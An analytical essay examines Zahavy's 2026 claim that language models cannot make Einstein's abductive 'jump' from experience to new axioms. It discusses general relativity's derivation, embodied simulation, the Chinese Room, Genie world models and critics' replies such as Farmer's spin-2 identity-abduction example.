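But finding a proof takes more than deduction. In the example, Lean performs the fourth step, and the assumptions don't determine the third. Somebody has to think of *m* + *n*, and in a hard problem the corresponding step may require an object that no one has considered. Peirce set apart the deductions in which a reasoner must introduce something the premises don't mention, such as an extra line in a geometrical figure. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) starts from Zahavy's division but argues that none of the three inferences alone explains where new mathematics comes from. If AlphaProof can come up with steps like *m*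 + *n*, some of the inventiveness that Zahavy attributes only to the jump is already present in the stage he concedes to AI.

### What an LLM would need to derive general relativity

Zahavy classifies Einstein's work from 1913 to 1915 as deduction. He calls it a "grueling, mechanical search" for mathematics that would satisfy Einstein's postulates. He thinks a modern LLM with the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915 "could plausibly derive General Relativity".

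A short derivation suggests that he is right. Suppose the assumptions include that the energy and momentum of matter, *T*ᵢₖ, are the source of gravity, that the curvature of spacetime responds to them, and that the equations hold in all coordinates. A natural candidate is

*R*ᵢₖ + *a* *g*ᵢₖ*R* = −κ*T*ᵢₖ,

with *a* still unknown.

1. Energy and momentum are conserved, so the divergence of *T*ᵢₖ, which measures how much of them appears from nowhere at each point, is zero.
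2. The divergence of the left side must then be zero too.
3. A theorem of geometry, the contracted Bianchi identity, makes the divergence of *R*ᵢₖ equal to half the rate of change of *R*.
4. The divergence of *a* *g*ᵢₖ*R* is *a* times the same rate of change, so the two together give (½ + *a*) times it.
5. This vanishes if *a* = −½. Otherwise *R* would have to be the same everywhere, which would rule out a star surrounded by empty space.

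The result is the equation that Einstein published on 25 November 1915. He did not know the identity in step 3, which would have saved him much trouble. In 1971 the mathematician David Lovelock proved that, in four dimensions, equations built from the metric and its first two derivatives can differ from Einstein's only by a multiple of the metric, now called the cosmological constant term. Comparison with Newton's law then fixes κ at 8π*G*/*c*⁴.

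The derivation takes five lines because the assumptions contain most of the theory. In an appendix, Zahavy lists seven requirements that Einstein had assembled, including the equivalence principle, agreement with Newton in weak fields, *T*ᵢₖ as the source, and free fall along the straightest paths in curved spacetime. The 1907 thought experiment about a falling observer led directly to only some of these. Einstein needed the rotating disc and Grossmann's help before he described gravity by a metric in 1912, a step that has no clear place in Zahavy's mapping. An LLM given only the equivalence principle would have far more to work out than one given all seven requirements.

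Zahavy also thinks that current systems could in theory have caught Einstein's mistake about static fields by trying different subsets of the axioms. Seven requirements have only 128 subsets, so a computer could try them all. But the false belief that space around a body at rest stays flat isn't one of the seven. Einstein and Grossmann used it to check whether their equations agreed with Newton's, and a program that only drops listed axioms can't drop it until a person or system notices the assumption and lists it. A careful formal derivation might expose it, because a proof checker rejects any step that depends on an unstated premise.

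Zahavy treats the search as deduction, but he blames its failure in 1913 on wrong axioms and finds no fault with the logic. If so, Einstein's work in 1915 included replacing axioms, which in the diagram belongs to the step from E to A. He replaced one in November 1915, when he redefined the gravitational field. The stage that Zahavy assigns to machines therefore contains at least one small jump, unless choosing a better definition from known mathematics doesn't count as a jump.

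Zahavy also sees an obstacle in what he calls a problem of intent. Olympiad contestants are given a statement to prove, but Einstein had none and was trying to build a model that predicts what happens. An AI that can prove theorems would still need to be told, or decide, which consequences are worth deriving. Mercury's orbit would have been one target, though Zahavy says it was "not considered important enough". Einstein's letter to Habicht and his calculations with Besso show that Einstein, at least, thought otherwise.

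### Verification and the missing new rule

Einstein's fourth and longest point in the letter is about comparing derived statements with experience. Zahavy says little about this comparison. He notes that deduction lacks the "external grounding" to validate a theory, and that the eclipse measurements came years after the equations. Elsewhere he uses "verification" to mean checking proofs and calls deduction "a verification step within the invention loop".

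Lean checks whether S follows from A, while an astronomer checks whether S agrees with E. Lean would have accepted a correct derivation of 18 arcseconds for Mercury from the *Entwurf* equations, because the equations do imply that figure. The only evidence against them was the observed figure of 43 arcseconds. Proof checking belongs to the logical part of Einstein's diagram, so success at it is not evidence that a machine can make the second intuitive link, from statements to experience.

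The jump also fits Peirce only loosely, because his standard abduction yields a case and the jump must yield a rule. The example in 爱范儿 is standard abduction. Someone lets go of an apple, sees it float and guesses that the lift she is standing in is falling freely. To guess this, she must already know that things float in a falling lift. Einstein used that knowledge to propose a new rule about gravity everywhere.

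Zahavy's bracketed "(or a new Rule)" covers Einstein's case, but it blurs the line between abduction and induction, because induction in his scheme also ends in a rule. One example is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees two to five pairs of coloured grids and has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second. By Zahavy's definitions this is induction, since it goes from cases and results to a rule, but he classes it as abduction because there are too few examples for statistics. On that reading, the two inferences differ in the amount of data, and abduction would have to become induction at some number of examples.

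Other writers use the same sketch without assigning stages to humans or machines. *The Socratic PAUSE* (November 2026) says that AI systems now contribute at every transition in it. The paper cites Google's Co-Scientist, which generated biomedical hypotheses. Laboratory experiments later confirmed some of the predictions. The paper also warns against reading the sketch as a division of labour in which AI makes the discoveries and researchers then justify them. That division is nearly the reverse of Zahavy's, in which humans supply the axioms and AI works out what follows.

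### From the January manuscript to the July accounts

The abstract on the conference's website matches the January one, but press accounts from around the time of the conference include material that the January manuscript lacks. The doctor comparison and the concession about known explanations come from The Decoder, which also reports a parallel with Archimedes, who supposedly found the principle of buoyancy when he felt the water rise in his bath.

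The concession changes the argument more than the examples do. In January Zahavy wrote, without qualification, that generative AI "lacks the mechanism for Abduction". If models can pick the best of several known explanations, they can perform abduction in one ordinary sense, and the claim narrows to saying that they cannot invent explanations nobody has yet put into words. This narrower claim is easier to defend but harder to test, because a researcher would have to establish that an explanation was absent from the model's training data.

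Archimedes makes a weak second example. The story of the crown comes from the Roman architect Vitruvius, who wrote about two centuries after Archimedes died, and it concerns volume rather than buoyancy. A kilogram of gold displaces about 52 cubic centimetres of water and a kilogram of silver about 95, so a crown of mixed metal displaces more than a pure gold one of the same weight. Archimedes deduced the principle of buoyancy in his treatise *On Floating Bodies* from a postulate about the pressure in fluids, but he doesn't say there how he came to the postulate.

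After the paper spread on social media in the summer, Zahavy wrote on X that it expressed his personal position and that he expected current methods to lead to many more discoveries. He added that he might be wrong, and that simply scaling up today's systems could produce new inventions in physics. That possibility conflicts with the conference abstract, which in July still described LLMs as "structurally incapable" of the jump. Zahavy nevertheless stood by the paper, and his case for the abstract's stronger claim depends on his view that Einstein found the equivalence principle by imagining what a body would feel.

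## January to July 2026: why the paper says the jump needs a simulated body

Zahavy's argument about the body has five steps, which he spreads over several sections of his paper:

1. Nobody can deduce axioms, because deduction starts from them, and Einstein could not have induced his from data that held so few surprises.
2. Einstein reached the equivalence principle by embodied simulation. He imagined a physical situation as someone inside it would feel it, and then explained what he had imagined.
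3. A large language model has no access to the things that words such as "weight" and "fall" refer to, so it cannot run a simulation of this kind.
4. It therefore cannot make the jump from experience to axioms.
5. An AI system that could act inside a physically consistent world model would have something like that access, and might make the jump.

The fourth step needs more support than the second and third, because a single case shows only one way of reaching a result. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 after a mould contaminated one of his dishes. Selman Waksman's laboratory found another antibiotic, streptomycin, in 1943 by testing large numbers of soil microbes. To conclude that LLMs are "structurally incapable" of the jump, Zahavy would have to show that embodied simulation is the only way to make it, which the history of one theory can't do.

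### Imagining an observation, then explaining it

Zahavy divides Einstein's thought experiment into two stages. In the first, the thinker imagines an observation. A physicist in a closed lift accelerating through deep space lets go of several objects, and the floor reaches them all at the same time. In the second, the thinker looks for an explanation. What the physicist experiences in the lift matches what he remembers of gravity on Earth, so Einstein inferred that the two are the same phenomenon and that the lift contains a real gravitational field. Zahavy calls the remembered sensation a "physical prior" and thinks it saved Einstein from searching through a great many possible axioms.

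Zahavy compares the first stage to test-time reinforcement learning, in which a system invents variations of a problem and learns by solving them. AlphaProof did this with its hardest Olympiad problems. He and his colleagues had also used the method on a chess position associated with Roger Penrose, in which Black has far more pieces but cannot break through. He sees an important difference in that variations in chess and mathematics obey fixed rules, whereas Einstein's "required inventing new axioms".

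His example doesn't support this. Moving the lift from Earth to deep space is like moving a chess piece, since Newton's rules apply in both places. A physics student in 1900 could have calculated when the floor would reach a dropped coin, and explained what the physicist saw by saying that the floor was accelerating. Zahavy writes that Einstein faced "a silence in the space of language" at this point, but physicists had words for both situations. They lacked a single explanation for two situations that look the same from inside. Einstein had made a similar complaint about the magnet and the coil in 1905, and making that complaint doesn't require a body.

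The sealed box also came late. Einstein used it in print in 1913, six years after adopting the equivalence principle, so it may have been a way of explaining the idea to others. The falling observer of 1907 is better evidence of his thinking at the time. Zahavy quotes an unpublished 1920 essay in which Einstein says that such an observer finds no gravitational field around him and may regard himself as at rest. The passage mentions no sensation, but Einstein did mention one in a 1922 lecture in Kyoto. According to notes by the physicist Jun Ishiwara, he recalled sitting in the patent office when it struck him that a man in free fall would not feel his own weight. The lecture supports Zahavy's second step better than anything he quotes, although Ishiwara wrote the notes in Japanese and Einstein was looking back fifteen years.

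Even so, Einstein couldn't have got the whole idea from his body. It depends on equal fall, and in daily life things don't seem to fall equally, since a hammer reaches the ground long before a leaf. Einstein knew about equal fall from physics, and in the passage Zahavy quotes, he calls it an "experimental law". Zahavy's conclusion that Einstein established his premises "solely through internal simulation" therefore leaves out a premise that a language model can find in textbooks.

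### Why ARC tests only the explanation

Zahavy thinks the ARC-AGI puzzles already test the second stage. In a simple puzzle, the first grid of a pair might contain one red square, and the second a red line from that square to the right-hand edge. Another pair might show the same change with a blue square in a different row. The solver guesses that every square grows into a line to the right, and applies this rule to a new grid. Zahavy counts this guess as an abductive leap.

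The puzzle's designer has already done the first stage by choosing which grids to put side by side. Nobody did this for Einstein, who had to think of comparing a room on Earth with a box in space. Zahavy adds that the puzzles leave out physical sensation.

If each ARC solution takes an abductive leap, as his classification implies, then language models could already make such leaps more than a year before he finished "LLMs can't jump". In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 per cent on a set of ARC puzzles when it was allowed a great deal of computation. Models would still have to choose an observation worth explaining. A third version of ARC, released as a preview in July 2025, comes closer to testing that. It is made up of small games without instructions, in which the player has to find out the rules and the goal by acting.

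### Thinking by doing

Zahavy calls this kind of discovery manipulative abduction, a term he borrows from the Italian philosopher Lorenzo Magnani. A person reasoning this way acts on something before she has a hypothesis, then forms one from the results. In the case of the dimming kitchen lights, she might switch appliances on and off without any theory until she saw the lights dim as the refrigerator started. Magnani's examples include geometers who add lines to a diagram to see what emerges, and Michael Faraday, who moved wires and magnets before he could say what he was looking for.

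Einstein only imagined the lift. Magnani's typical cases involve things outside the head, but Zahavy extends the term to mental models. This matters for his claim that manipulation gives access to "knowledge beyond the reach of pure deduction". A real magnet can surprise Faraday because it obeys the laws of nature whether he knows them or not, whereas an imagined magnet behaves as the person imagining it expects. She may still notice something she had overlooked, as people do when they count the windows of their house from memory, but she can't measure an unknown force that way.

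In the summer account of the paper, "manipulative abduction" has yet another meaning. According to The Decoder, Zahavy uses it for inventing a cause that language has no template for yet. In January the term described a way of working, but here it describes a kind of result. Someone could reach such a result by working only with equations, or could handle magnets all day and come up with a well-known explanation. If the term just means inventing a new kind of cause, the claim that LLMs can't do it leaves open whether a body would help.

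### Symbol grounding and the Chinese Room

The third step of the argument, about what words refer to, draws on two older debates. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every character she looks up is defined by more characters, so she never reaches the things they refer to, such as a horse or a colour. Harnad argued that some basic symbols have to connect directly to sensory experience, and that other symbols can then be defined in terms of them. A child who knows horses and stripes by sight can be told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and will recognise the first one she sees.

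John Searle had published the other argument in 1980. In it, an English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to put together answers that read like a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word, and Searle concluded that running the right program isn't enough for a computer to understand language. Zahavy calls LLMs "high-dimensional 'Chinese Rooms'" and cites Harnad for the phrase, while The Decoder names Searle.

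Searle's Chinese room is a poor fit for Zahavy's conclusion. By assumption, the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, so if a Chinese physicist could produce a new theory of gravity when asked, the room could too. Searle was arguing about whether anyone in the room understands Chinese, while Zahavy makes a claim about what a system can produce, so Zahavy needs a further premise that a system can't produce a new axiom without understanding it.

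Searle also rejected the kind of remedy Zahavy proposes. Some critics argued that the program would understand if it controlled a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replied that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and the man could process those by the rulebook too. Harnad was more hopeful about sensors, but he meant real ones that respond to real objects, whereas a simulated lift connects a system to another program.

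Harnad's zebra raises a doubt about the third step. A system that has some grounded words can learn others from text, and many current models also learn from images. *ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether models that learn mostly without a body show signs of embodied cognition, and introduces a benchmark to measure this with questions about interactions seen from a first-person viewpoint. Zahavy cites critics who find that LLMs struggle with spatial problems that toddlers solve easily. That is a fair criticism of how well LLMs reason, but developers can reduce such errors, and the errors don't show that something is impossible.

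For the equivalence principle, the missing sensation is also unusually simple. A phone's accelerometer reads about 9.81 metres per second squared when the phone lies on a table, and the same when it lies on the floor of a rocket accelerating at that rate in deep space. When the phone falls, the reading drops to almost zero. For the purposes of the argument, the sensation Einstein imagined can therefore be reduced to one number that is the same in two situations. A reader can learn that from a sentence without ever having felt heavy in a lift.

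### What Genie adds to Veo

Zahavy doesn't think a video generator would be enough. Google's Veo can produce a convincing clip of an apple falling from a branch. He attributes this to the training videos, in which unsupported objects nearly always fall, and denies that Veo models gravity. His Google DeepMind colleagues Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), however, credit Veo 2 and Veo 3 with "a deep understanding of intuitive physics" in *Genie 3*.

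According to Zahavy, Veo lacks the ability to intervene. Suppose that a thousand videos show two carts rolling side by side at the same speed. A hidden rod may connect them, or each may have its own motor. Both explanations fit every video, and more videos of the same kind won't decide between them. Someone who grabs one cart finds out at once, because the other stops if a rod connects them and rolls on if it has its own motor. Zahavy cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who made this difference between seeing and doing central to his work on causes.

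Google DeepMind's Genie models let a user or a program act in the scene. The first of them, from 2024, learned from videos of platform games that came with no record of which buttons the players had pressed. It worked roughly as follows:

1. One network compares successive frames and sums up the change between them with one of eight codes.
2. A second network has to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the code.
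3. Training rewards good predictions, so the codes come to stand for whatever best explains the change, such as a step to the left or a jump.
4. After training, a player supplies the codes, and the second network draws what happens next.

Zahavy sees "a fundamental shift" in this. He writes that an AI would have to be able to cut the lift's cable to repeat Einstein's experiment. In a suitable simulator, an agent could stand in a hanging lift, let go of a coin and watch it drop. It could then cut the cable, let go of another coin and see it float beside its hand. It could also put the lift in deep space, first without an engine and then with one, and compare all four cases. The coin would float in the falling lift just as it does in the drifting one, and drop in the hanging lift just as it does in the accelerating one.

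But Genie also learns by predicting frames. It generates the most likely continuation given an action, while Veo generates the most likely continuation given a description. If the apple in Veo falls only because apples usually fall in videos, the same is true of the apple in Genie and of whatever happens when an agent cuts the cable. An experimenter who grabs a simulated cart finds out what the simulator has learned about carts, rather than how real carts behave.

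Zahavy seems aware of this, because he puts his hopes in future versions that work with "a consistent latent physics manifold rather than just pixels". Such a simulator would track hidden quantities, such as each object's position, speed and mass, update them by the same rules every time, and draw the picture from them.

### Interactive world models in late 2026

By the time of the paper's conference, world models had become a separate field. Ars Technica's *Simulating everything, sort of* (2026) reported in July that LLMs were no longer the only kind of AI attracting high expectations and massive funding rounds.

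When Zahavy wrote the paper, Genie 3 was the latest version. Parker-Holder and Fruchter reported that it drew 24 frames a second, stayed largely consistent for several minutes and could reproduce how a place had looked up to a minute earlier. A user could also type in an event, such as a change of weather, and they recommended this for giving agents "what if" situations to learn from. But the agent did not necessarily cause these events itself, and they listed its narrow range of direct actions as a limitation. For example, an agent could have walked around the lift while somebody else typed that the cable had snapped.

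In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) introduced the next version on 27 October 2026, with sound and what they call advanced physics. In *Genie 4 is now available*, Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced on 18 November that Google would open it to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan. Users can now change a scene in plain language while it runs. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes a robotics experiment in which the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a multi-step plan and passes the steps to the simulator as captions. With this arrangement, a language model could tell the simulator to cut the cable.

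Genie 4 also uses Gemini models to interpret the user's prompts and help keep the scene coherent. Zahavy proposed world models to make up for what language models lack, but this one, the newest from his own company, relies partly on Gemini models to determine what happens next.

Google DeepMind says a session lasts around a minute, which is shorter than with Genie 3. That would be enough for the experiment, since a lift that falls 200 metres reaches the bottom in 6.4 seconds. Accuracy is a bigger problem. The company warns that objects and details can shift over time, especially after several complicated changes. Popular AI (2026), in the newsletter article *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, reports that viewers saw a castle tower turn from square to round during a demonstration. It adds that the launch examples came without a reproducible physics benchmark, and that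 a watermelon can burst convincingly in one clip and still not obey the same laws of force and momentum in the next hundred.

An agent looking for a law has to know that an odd result comes from the world, not a glitch. If a coin hangs in the air in Genie 4, it may be in free fall, or the model may have simulated it incorrectly.

### New physics from an old simulator

A more accurate simulator would raise a harder problem, because its builders can only include physics that they already know or that their videos contain. Two kinds of hypothetical simulator from 1907 illustrate this.

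The first simulator learns from ordinary film. Feathers flutter in nearly all the footage, so they would flutter in the simulated lift, and an agent might conclude that heavy things fall faster. Hardly any of the footage would be shot from inside something in free fall. A present-day simulator can learn from recordings of astronauts on the space station, but engineers had to understand gravity very well before anyone could make those recordings.

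The second runs on Newton's equations. In this one the coin and the feather drop together in an airless lift, and the agent finds that a lift at rest on Earth and one that accelerates in space look alike. So far the simulator has helped. The agent now shines a beam of light across both. In the accelerating lift, the floor rises while the light crosses, so the beam hits the far wall slightly lower than it started. If the lift is 3 metres wide, the light takes a hundred-millionth of a second, and the drop is

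½ × 9.81 × (10⁻⁸)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres,

which is less than a third of the width of a proton. In the lift on Earth, a programmer who assumed that gravity doesn't act on light would have the beam go straight across. An agent with perfect instruments would then find a difference between the two lifts and reject the equivalence principle.

Einstein could not have learned from his body, or from a simulator with the old physics, that light behaves the same way in both lifts. He reached that conclusion by trusting a partial match between the lifts and extending it to everything, even though this contradicted the accepted equations.

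A simulator could still help by bringing a coincidence to an agent's attention, as the thought of a falling man did for Einstein. His imagination had also learned from ordinary physics, and he had never been in free fall for more than a moment. The agent would then have to propose that the coincidence holds generally, work out what follows and compare the results with real measurements. A language model could, for example, request a short simulated scene while reasoning and treat it as a hypothesis to examine. In the abstract, Zahavy identifies translating a simulation into formal axioms as the critical bottleneck, but a better simulator only supplies more material to translate.

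### Einstein's reply to Hadamard

Zahavy's case for bodily imagination has better support in Einstein's reply to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard than in the letter to Solovine, which does not mention a body. In *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field*, Hadamard (1945) used a questionnaire that a Swiss journal had sent to mathematicians forty years earlier. One question asked whether their mental images were visual, auditory or "motor", meaning connected with movement.

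Einstein answered that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking. He worked with "certain signs and more or less clear images", which he could call up and combine at will. His were "visual and some of muscular type". This "combinatory play" seemed to him the essential feature of productive thought, and it came before any logical construction in words. He then had to search laboriously for the words.

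Zahavy quotes Einstein's sentence about words but not the one about muscles, which would have supported his argument better. The reply fits Zahavy's picture of an inventor who works without language and later translates the result. It is also Einstein's own testimony, given in answer to a direct question.

Einstein's account to Hadamard gives the paper's argument less support than it needs. He was describing his thinking in general, more than 35 years after he imagined the falling observer, and he told Hadamard he was not satisfied with his answers. He spoke of signs as well as images, and said the play among them was meant to be analogous to the logical connections he was looking for, which sounds more abstract than imagining a fall. A "muscular" element might be the feeling of weight in a lift, or just a sense of pushing one idea towards another. Hadamard also warned that people who observe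 their own thinking may disturb it, although he thought the risk was smaller for some stages of invention than for other mental processes.

His other correspondents differed too. The mathematician George Pólya told him that the decisive idea often came with a well-chosen word or sentence. If some inventive people think in words, invention can't require thinking without them.

An LLM doesn't do all its work in words either. Between its input and output text, it transforms long lists of numbers that don't correspond one-to-one with words. It has learned those numbers largely from text, which is Zahavy's real objection. Einstein's remark about his own mind doesn't settle whether that matters.

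### Sampling is not deduction

Einstein wrote that no logical path leads to the axioms. If computers could only follow logical paths, this would rule out the jump for every machine, including one with a world model. But an LLM samples its next word from a learned probability distribution, without explicit logical rules, rather than deducing it from the text before it, as Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) describe in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*

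Suppose that a model has to complete the sentence "The kitchen lights dim because of", and gives a loose wire a probability of 0.6, the refrigerator 0.3 and a poltergeist 0.1. A setting called the temperature, *T*, changes these to

*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*).

At *T* = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. At *T* = 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so the model picks the less obvious causes more often. The sentence does not imply any of the causes, so the model has not followed a logical path in Einstein's sense.

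A computer's exact arithmetic doesn't make a language model's answer a deduction, even though the same starting number for its random choices will produce the same answer again. The arithmetic is how the chip produces the words, while deduction concerns how the words relate to one another. Floridi and colleagues make a similar point with a man who wears a suit whenever his morning coin toss comes up heads. His clothes look random to his coworkers, but anyone who has seen the coin can predict them. A brain may also follow the laws of physics exactly, and nobody concludes from this that Einstein deduced his axioms.

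None of this shows that LLMs have good intuition, since random processes such as dice rolls don't follow logic either. Floridi and colleagues think that LLMs seem to manage at least weak abduction, offering a plausible explanation without committing to it. They attribute this to the human reasoning recorded in the training text and deny that the models really perform abductive inferences. They also stress that a model on its own does not check its explanations against the world. These doubts about truth and testing apply to familiar explanations as much as to new ones. Einstein's sentence is compatible with both their view and its opposite.

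### Mathematics, Kepler and Marx

Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences. He thinks every field needs the jump, but that in mathematics and computer science the "experience" it starts from may be an abstract landscape of formal systems, or a goal such as generality. His argument for a simulated body therefore doesn't apply to those fields. A program can already act in such a landscape by trying a definition in Lean and checking which proofs succeed. By Zahavy's reasoning, a language model combined with a proof checker might be able to jump in mathematics, and his title, which refers to LLMs in general, is broader than his argument.

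He also allows that things other than bodily sensation can guide a discoverer. His examples are Kepler's belief in a central Sun, which he calls Neoplatonic, and an "objective anger" that he says drove Karl Marx's model of capital. He suggests that inventive machines could use simulation to test strong beliefs like these.

Kepler learned Copernicus's system from his teacher Michael Mästlin as a student in Tübingen, and he preferred it for religious and philosophical reasons, not because he had imagined how it feels to orbit the Sun. A language model can read Copernicus and the Neoplatonists too. It would also need to hold on to one idea through years of poor results, as Kepler did while he tried to fit the orbit of Mars. Developers who wanted that persistence would have to train for it whether or not the model had a simulated body.

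## August to November 2026: replies that dispute the jump

Zahavy's first critics replied to his paper within a month of the conference in Seoul. Most accept Einstein's loop, and several also agree with Zahavy that the step from E to A is abduction. They disagree with him about what that step requires.

### A diagram in place of a body

In August, Farmer set out to refute what he calls the Embodiment Necessity Thesis, that a reasoner needs continuous bodily contact with the world to perform scientific abduction. The thesis is stronger than Zahavy's view, since Zahavy would accept a simulated lift instead of bodily contact. But one abductive act by a language model would count against both views, because Zahavy denies that such models can make the jump at all.

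Farmer keeps the whole cycle except for the body, which he replaces with a good representation. He thinks this can serve the same purpose by revealing structure that another representation hides. For example, when an engineer plots a machine's position against its speed, she adds no information to her columns of figures. But if the machine settles into a steady rhythm, the plot shows a closed loop that she might never have noticed in the columns.

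He concentrates on identity abduction, in which someone proposes that two structures that look different are the same object under an explicit correspondence. A textbook example pairs a weight on a spring with a circuit containing a coil and a capacitor. Their equations have the same form, with the coil's inductance *L* replacing the weight's mass *m* and the inverse of the capacitance, 1/*C*, replacing the spring's stiffness *k*. The weight bounces √(*k*/*m*)/2π times a second, so the circuit should oscillate 1/(2π√(*LC*)) times a second. For a coil of one millihenry and a capacitor of one microfarad, that is about 5,000 times a second, which anyone with an oscilloscope can check.

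Farmer counts an episode as identity abduction only if it meets four conditions:

1. Nobody supplied the correspondence in the prompt or the surrounding context.
2. The reasoner states which object corresponds to which, and doesn't just point to a resemblance.
3. The correspondence has at least one consequence that others can verify independently.
4. The reasoner proposes the correspondence first and checks it afterwards.

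Balani and Panda (2026) suggest in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* that Einstein's equivalence principle may belong in this category. It seems to qualify, because Einstein matched an accelerating box with a box at rest in a gravitational field and worked out a consequence for light that Pound and Rebka checked 53 years later.

Farmer's main example dates from 10 July 2026. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that accepts images, received a figure about gravitational-wave memory, the small permanent change in distance that a passing gravitational wave can leave between two free-floating objects. The only instruction was to search the web for similar-looking images and examine their sources for possible improvements to the theory in the figure.

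Claude noticed that short double-headed arrows covered a sphere in the figure. Astronomers draw equivalent lines, often without arrowheads, to show weak lensing, the slight stretching of distant galaxies' images by the gravity of matter in front of them. The two ends of each line look alike because a stretch looks the same after half a turn, a symmetry that physicists call spin-2. Claude then proposed that the mathematics of memory is equivalent to the 1993 method of Nick Kaiser and Gordon Squires for mapping matter from this stretching.

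The algebra supports the proposal. Any pattern on a sphere is a sum of standard patterns numbered ℓ = 0, 1, 2 and so on, with finer detail at higher numbers. In both fields, physicists can calculate the stretching from a smooth map and then work back to a map. This round trip multiplies each pattern by a number proportional to

(ℓ − 1)ℓ(ℓ + 1)(ℓ + 2),

which is 24 for ℓ = 2 and 120 for ℓ = 3. For ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 1 it is zero, so neither method can recover a uniform background or a simple slope from one side of the sky to the other. In a numerical check, the lensing method recovered an artificial memory signal to about one part in 10¹⁶. That is the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, so the check confirms the algebra but tells physicists nothing new about nature.

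Farmer gives several reasons for caution. The session belonged to a longer project with the same model, so he can't rule out that earlier material had given it a hint. The figure contained labels and equations as well as drawings. A person had chosen the strategy of looking for similar pictures, and the same workflow produced both the idea and the first checks.

The two fields were also less isolated than Farmer suggests when he writes that they share no vocabulary precise enough to lead from one to the other. Ezra Newman and Roger Penrose developed the mathematics of these spin-2 patterns in 1966 for work on gravitational radiation, and cosmologists borrowed it in the 1990s. A model trained on both literatures would have processed the same symbols in each.

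One real jump by an LLM would refute Zahavy's claim that LLMs are "structurally incapable" of jumping, even if they nearly always failed. It would not show how often they succeed, or whether they can begin such a search without a person's suggestion.

But it isn't clear that this episode was a jump in Zahavy's sense. Claude connected two pieces of mathematics that physicists had already written down, and whether they matched could be checked with algebra. Einstein claimed that his two boxes would also match for light and clocks, where he had no measurements and the accepted equations implied otherwise. Zahavy could therefore accept everything Farmer reports and still deny that a language model has proposed a new law of nature. Farmer does not expect his method to produce causal explanations. He designed a benchmark of thirty figures, including decoys that look alike but differ mathematically,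 but had not run it when he published the paper.

### General relativity from a spin-2 particle

On 8 August the AI researcher Yong Zheng-Xin published a reply under the title "Hot take: LLM can 'jump'". As Balani and Panda summarise it, he objected that Einstein's route to general relativity was not the only one. The physicist Richard Feynman later reconstructed the theory from special relativity and quantum field theory, in which particles carry forces. He presented the reconstruction in lectures at Caltech in 1962 and 1963. In outline, it runs as follows:

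1. Gravity has unlimited range and weakens with the square of the distance. The particle that carries it, the graviton, must therefore have no mass, because a massive particle gives a force that fades away much faster.
2. A particle of spin 1, such as the photon, makes like charges repel. Masses attract each other, which suggests spin 0 or spin 2.
3. A spin-0 field would not bend light, because the quantity it responds to is zero for light. Starlight does bend near the Sun, so the graviton has spin 2.
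4. The simplest equations for a massless spin-2 field are consistent only if the energy and momentum of its source are conserved. Matter alone doesn't conserve them, because it exchanges energy with the field. The field's own energy therefore has to count as part of the source.
5. This addition changes the equations, which changes the field's energy, which requires a further addition, and so on without end. The sum of all these corrections gives Einstein's equations, except that a cosmological constant term remains possible.

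This derivation shows that all bodies fall equally without using the thought experiment of a falling man. Steven Weinberg showed in 1964 that a massless spin-2 particle must act on all forms of energy with the same strength. On Einstein's diagram, equal fall would move from the axioms (A) to the derived statements (S).

Nobody could have followed this route in 1907. Physicists introduced spin in 1925 and quantum field theory a few years later, and Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli published the equations for a spin-2 field in 1939. The third step also relies on the bending of starlight, which astronomers first measured in 1919. However, Mercury's orbit could also have ruled out Nordström's theory, the simplest spin-0 theory.

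A version without quantum theory was possible somewhat earlier. It needs strict energy conservation and a field with ten components in flat spacetime, which Hermann Minkowski described in 1907 and 1908. Einstein came close to this when he counted the field's energy as a source of gravity in the *Entwurf* theory. But physicists completed such derivations only in the 1950s, when they already knew the answer. In 2008 the physicist Thanu Padmanabhan argued that the usual versions need more assumptions than their authors state.

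Yong's example is strong evidence that embodied imagination isn't the only way to reach Einstein's equations. It is weaker evidence that a language model could have found them, because the derivation starts from quantum theory, which physicists also had to make jumps to reach. The example also can't be used to test models today, because they learn from textbooks that include Feynman's version.

### Planck and the price of an error

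Balani and Panda agree with Farmer and Yong that a reasoner doesn't need a body, but they think language models lack something else. Their example is Max Planck's quantum hypothesis of 1900, that matter exchanges energy with radiation of frequency ν only in units of *h*ν, where *h* is a constant of nature. In their account, classical physics predicted that a hot body would give off infinite energy at high frequencies (the ultraviolet catastrophe), and Planck could not tolerate an infinite error. They infer that a reasoner abandons a rule when the rule's errors have too high a physical cost, in the literal sense.

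Their criterion is that a system can generate a genuinely new axiom only if

∂*E*/∂ε > 0,

where *E* is the physical cost of an operation and ε is the difference between the system's answer and the true one. They argue that an LLM fails this test because a wrong answer takes no more energy than a right one.

They support the argument with a theorem about entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next words:

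*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

A model that gives the loose wire a probability of 0.6, the refrigerator 0.3 and the poltergeist 0.1 has an entropy of 0.90. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.11. The theorem states that if the weights and temperature are fixed, *H* depends only on them and on the text so far. Balani and Panda conclude that *H* does not depend on whether the text is familiar or calls for reasoning beyond the training data.

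The premise is true of any fixed program, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because how familiar the text is depends on the text. A smoke alarm responds only to its circuit and the air that reaches it, yet it goes off more often when something is burning. A model's entropy could likewise rise on hard problems, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

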